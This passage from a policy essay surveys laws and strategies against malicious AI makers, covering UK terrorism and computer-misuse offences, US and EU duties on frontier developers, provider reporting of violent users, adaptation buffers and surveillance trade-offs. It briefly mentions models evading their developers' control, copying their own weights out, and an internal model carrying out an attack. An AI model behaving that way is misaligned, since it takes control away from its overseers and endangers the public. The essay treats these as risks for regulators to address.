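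British law on hacking is similarly broad. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make or adapt a program intending that someone will use it for a computer crime, even if the maker has not yet given it to anyone. The law was written with simpler hacking tools in mind, but an agent fine-tuned to break into networks appears to fit the wording.

One gap concerns motive, because British law requires terrorism to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, and the authorities did not classify the attack as terrorism. In *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, Hall (2025) advised against widening the definition and proposed a separate offence of planning a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist motive. This offence would also cover a maker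 who simply hated everyone. In April 2026, Hall wrote in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that proposals for a law on people fixated on violence seemed inevitable "in due course".

Another gap concerns chatbots that encourage violence. The offence of encouraging terrorism involves one person publishing a statement to others, and a chatbot is not a person. Hall finds that present terrorism law would rarely, if ever, allow a prosecution if someone designed a chatbot to draw lonely people into terrorism through private conversations. He knew of no chatbot built for that purpose. The nearest case he found was Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Chail had confided in a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend.

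#### Banning the tool itself

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt anything for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. "Anything" includes programs, electronic information and services, so it appears to cover a fine-tuned image model. Prosecutors don't have to show that anybody used the tool to make an image. The Act has defences for people who received the tool unasked and did not keep it for long, people who had no reason to suspect what it was, and those investigating crime. The offence did not take effect when the Act became law in April 2026, because ministers have to bring it into force separately. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the Act also creates an offence for tools that generate intimate images.

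This precedent is harder to extend to weapons or hacking. Sexual images of children are illegal for almost everyone, so a tool made to produce them has hardly any lawful use. A model that is good at finding software flaws or explaining how viruses spread has many lawful uses, so a court would have to decide what its maker intended it for.

Hall considered a similar offence for terrorist chatbots but found problems with it. If the offence depended on intent, it could apply to the developer of an ordinary model with millions of users, since English law can treat a person as intending a result that he knows is virtually certain. It could also apply to somebody experimenting with a chatbot for satire. If prosecutors instead had to prove that the maker designed the program to produce terrorist material in the narrow legal sense, they would rarely succeed. Hall therefore recommended that the government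 consider banning programs specifically designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. This offence would cover most terrorist propaganda and be easier to prove.

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, agreed in her *Response to the 2023 annual report* (2025) to include Hall's recommendation in the government's wider plans for AI legislation. She accepted that terrorism law is hard to apply to developers and data engineers who work on a model long before anyone misuses it. Hall's recommendation would help with propaganda, but it would add little against a maker planning a computer or biological attack, because other offences already cover him if prosecutors can prove his purpose.

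### What the law requires of developers

California, New York and the European Union impose duties on companies that train very large models. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model has to contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, but excludes risks from information that people could easily find without AI.

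Large developers in California must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. They must also send the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This matters because an internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But each company largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

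New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours for most incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 also places its duties on developers. The EU's code of practice asks companies to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply either way. A company that signs must report within five days if a model's weights are stolen or if the model copies its own weights out of the company, so staff don't need to establish who was responsible before they report.

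A malicious maker who fine-tunes a downloaded model has no duties under these laws, because he uses too little compute to count as a developer of a frontier model. The laws can affect him only through the company that made the original model. That company may find a dangerous capability during its assessment and delay publishing the weights, or it may guard them better against theft. If it has already published them, he can keep using his copy whatever the company later reports.

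A large company whose leaders wanted to do harm would be subject to the laws but could lie in its reports. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, which might matter to a careless company but would hardly deter someone planning mass murder. The legal requirements work best on developers that already want to avoid a catastrophe but might otherwise cut corners on safety to beat a competitor.

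### Finding the maker

Providers of hosted models are sometimes the first to learn of a plot. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish reports on the misuse they find, which help other companies and the police recognise the same methods. But closing an account doesn't stop its owner from continuing elsewhere. The missile engineers in Yemen, for example, could do so with the software they had already finished. If a user is dangerous, the provider also has to decide whether to call the police.

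One such decision by OpenAI became a public controversy in 2026. In February, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June because of violent content. Some employees had wanted to tell the police, but the company decided the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent plan. It contacted the police only after the shooting. It then found that the attacker had opened a second account.

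OpenAI has since loosened its criteria so it can report a user who has not named a target, a method or a date. It said it would have reported the first account under the new rules. A report might have saved lives, but nobody can be sure. The local police already knew the attacker, had visited the home because of mental health concerns, and had once removed guns from it and later returned them.

Therapists face a similar decision. Since a California court's *Tarasoff* ruling in 1976, therapists in many American states have had a duty, or at least permission, to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask further questions, while a provider may have only a few violent messages from someone who could be planning an attack, writing a novel or describing an unwanted thought. If providers set a low threshold, they would report many such people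 to the police, and some who need help might stop talking about violence. Trained reviewers and a fast route for urgent cases reduce these harms but don't remove them.

If the maker runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no provider can report him, so investigators have to rely on older sources: suspicious purchases, worried relatives, seized computers and informers.

These sources can work well when plotters talk to one another. Hall describes a neo-Nazi group on the messaging service Telegram that required applicants to answer questions about their beliefs and prove they were white. An undercover officer still got in. Courts in England convicted the founder and three others of terrorism offences, and a Scottish court dealt with another member who had discussed firebombing a synagogue. When a maker uses AI in place of accomplices, the police have fewer people to approach undercover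 or persuade to talk.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

If police can't count on finding every maker, others have to prepare for some attacks to happen. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, which discusses GAO's covert test of chatbots, calls the chatbots' refusals a weak defence and says most of the defences behind them are unfinished.

How long defenders have to prepare depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities spread. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an adaptation buffer. It begins when people know that a dangerous capability is coming, usually because a leading developer's model has it or nearly has it, and ends when the capability is widely available.

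Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes two policy aims. One is to watch or limit the most advanced models, which need huge computing clusters. The other is to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it. The second gets harder every year because the cost of any given capability falls. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

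If a defence takes $D$ months to put in place and the buffer lasts $B$ months, attackers have an unprotected period of

$$G = \max(0,\ D-B)$$

Suppose the buffer is four months (an invented figure) and defenders start work at once. A software update that takes three months to write and install is in place a month before attackers get the capability. Replacing old hospital equipment takes nine months, so hospitals remain vulnerable for five months after attackers get it.

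Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, or researchers could do so by forecasting it sooner. Two months of delay and two months of earlier warning would cut the five-month gap to one month. Delaying release is a more modest use of access measures than trying to stop a capability from ever spreading, and it gives a clear reason to restrict a model temporarily even if everybody expects open models to catch up.

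She suggests using the extra time to educate companies that run critical infrastructure, put the best models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and monitor for new diseases. She offers these as examples and says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She also admits that the strategy may fail if AI advances very quickly, or if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all.

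Toner doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against loss of control, because people have little experience with machines more capable than themselves. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation more broadly, as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a certain extent. This includes avoiding harmful use, defending against it and repairing the damage, and the paper applies the idea to loss of control as well as cyberterrorism. Backups, for example, let a company restore its records whether a malicious maker or a badly trained agent deleted them. Toner's doubt applies more strongly to systems that could get around people's defences.

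Governments may require possible victims to pay for some of these defences. A British law due to take effect in 2027 will require venues that hold 200 or more people to prepare for terrorist attacks. Hall doubts whether this burden on businesses and volunteers can be justified. A similar duty to prepare for AI-assisted attacks would be easier to justify for a power company than for a village hall.

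### Does better AI favour attack or defence?

Defenders can use improved models too, so the balance depends on which side gains more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that as both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

A simplified version of their argument about software shows why. Suppose that a program has $V$ flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability $x$, independently of each other. Defenders fix every flaw they find before anyone can exploit it. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is

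$$E = Vx(1-x)$$

If attackers and defenders both have tools that find 10% of 100 flaws, attackers have about nine usable flaws. At 50% they have 25, the maximum. At 90% the number falls to nine again, because defenders have found nearly all the flaws. OpenAI's search for flaws in Firefox and Linux fits the later part of this pattern, where better tools leave attackers with fewer usable flaws, if the developers fix what it found before attackers get similar tools.

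But a fix works only on computers that have installed it. If a fraction $u$ of computers gets each fix in time, the average computer has $Vx(1-ux)$ usable flaws. With half of computers updated, that is about 10 flaws when the tools find 10%, 38 when they find 50%, and 50 when they find 90%. Attackers keep gaining as the tools improve, and defenders never get the later advantage. Help with installing updates could therefore matter more than a better tool for finding flaws.

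Vaccines take much longer to deploy than software patches. A company can send a patch around the world in hours for almost nothing, but a vaccine has to pass safety trials, and then people have to manufacture, transport and inject it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Faster design by AI would have saved very little of that time. Preparing factories and trial sites in advance might save more, as might antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

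In the earlier example with a four-month buffer, a well-organised software company could finish in time, while vaccine makers starting from nothing would probably be months late. This is a strong reason to restrict biological capabilities for longer than most hacking capabilities. There are exceptions, since some factories and hospitals run machines that their owners can rarely update, and a stock of good masks can protect people from a new virus on the first day.

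### Surveillance and its dangers

Watching everyone closely enough to stop attackers before they act would avoid the need to be ready for every attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes an extreme version, a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers examine what it flags and intervene if necessary. Bostrom offers this as a thought experiment and discusses its dangers at length, but he argues that if a technology let almost anyone destroy civilisation, something like it might be the only way to survive. He also thinks stronger global governance might be necessary, because one country that refused to police its own people could endanger everyone else.

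An officer watching the cameras might well notice a maker training a harmful model at home, whereas no AI company could. The system would also help against groups that use no AI. But it would give whoever controlled it enormous power over everybody else. A government could use the same cameras to find journalists' sources, its opponents and members of disliked religions, and people would find it very hard to organise against it while being watched.

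Suppose universal surveillance cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.1% to 0.01%, but created a 0.2% yearly chance of a tyranny that nobody could remove. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the surveillance would do more harm than good. Bostrom's case for surveillance holds only if the risk from small groups is high enough, and if surveillance reduces that risk without creating a greater one from the state.

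Less extreme measures can also go wrong. Hall cites Turkey, which treated anyone who had used the encrypted messaging app ByLock as a member of a banned terrorist organisation. A government that treated everyone who downloaded an unrestricted AI model as a plotter would make the same mistake. Hall also warned in 2026 that exceptional counter-terrorism powers tend to spread into ordinary criminal law, where nobody has the job of reviewing them, as he once did. His example was a border security bill that borrowed from terrorism law to fight organised immigration crime.

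Toner rejects permanent surveillance as ineffective and damaging to freedom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enforcement was at least partly possible because bombs need enriched uranium. Running a downloaded model requires no comparable material, so governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Targeted warrants, independent judges and time limits on new powers suit the known threat better than permanent surveillance, though a technology that let any one person kill millions would strengthen Bostrom's case considerably.

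### Cooperation between states

International cooperation matters because the maker of a harmful AI, his computers and his victims may all be in different countries. Countries can cooperate without a world government. Police in one country can ask another to find a suspect or shut down a rented server, and governments can warn one another about new attack methods.

China and the United States share some interest in preventing AI misuse, since a terrorist who learns to make a pathogen could threaten both. The Brookings Institution's *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019. The essays examine whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by people who don't work for a state. Warning a rival about a weakness can reveal how a government found it, and the rival might exploit the weakness. Sharing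 methods for screening DNA orders is easier because it exposes fewer secrets.

Two United Nations bodies, one for counter-terrorism and one for research on crime, have called for closer cooperation between governments and tighter regulation of open-source AI platforms. Koithara's *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'* reports that the two bodies surveyed 27 experts, of whom 44% thought terrorist use of AI very likely and the rest somewhat likely. The sample was small, and the UN bodies had found no confirmed use of AI in a terrorist attack. Tech Against Terrorism has since documented such cases.

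The UN's members have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism, and a government could use an international agreement to pursue opponents whom others regard as legitimate. An agreement about particular acts would avoid some of that difficulty. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, already requires every state to prohibit non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It doesn't require states to agree on which groups are terrorists, and its wording applies whether or not a group uses AI to design the weapon. But there is no equivalent resolution for computer attacks, and some states still lack the laws or trained staff to carry out Resolution 1540.
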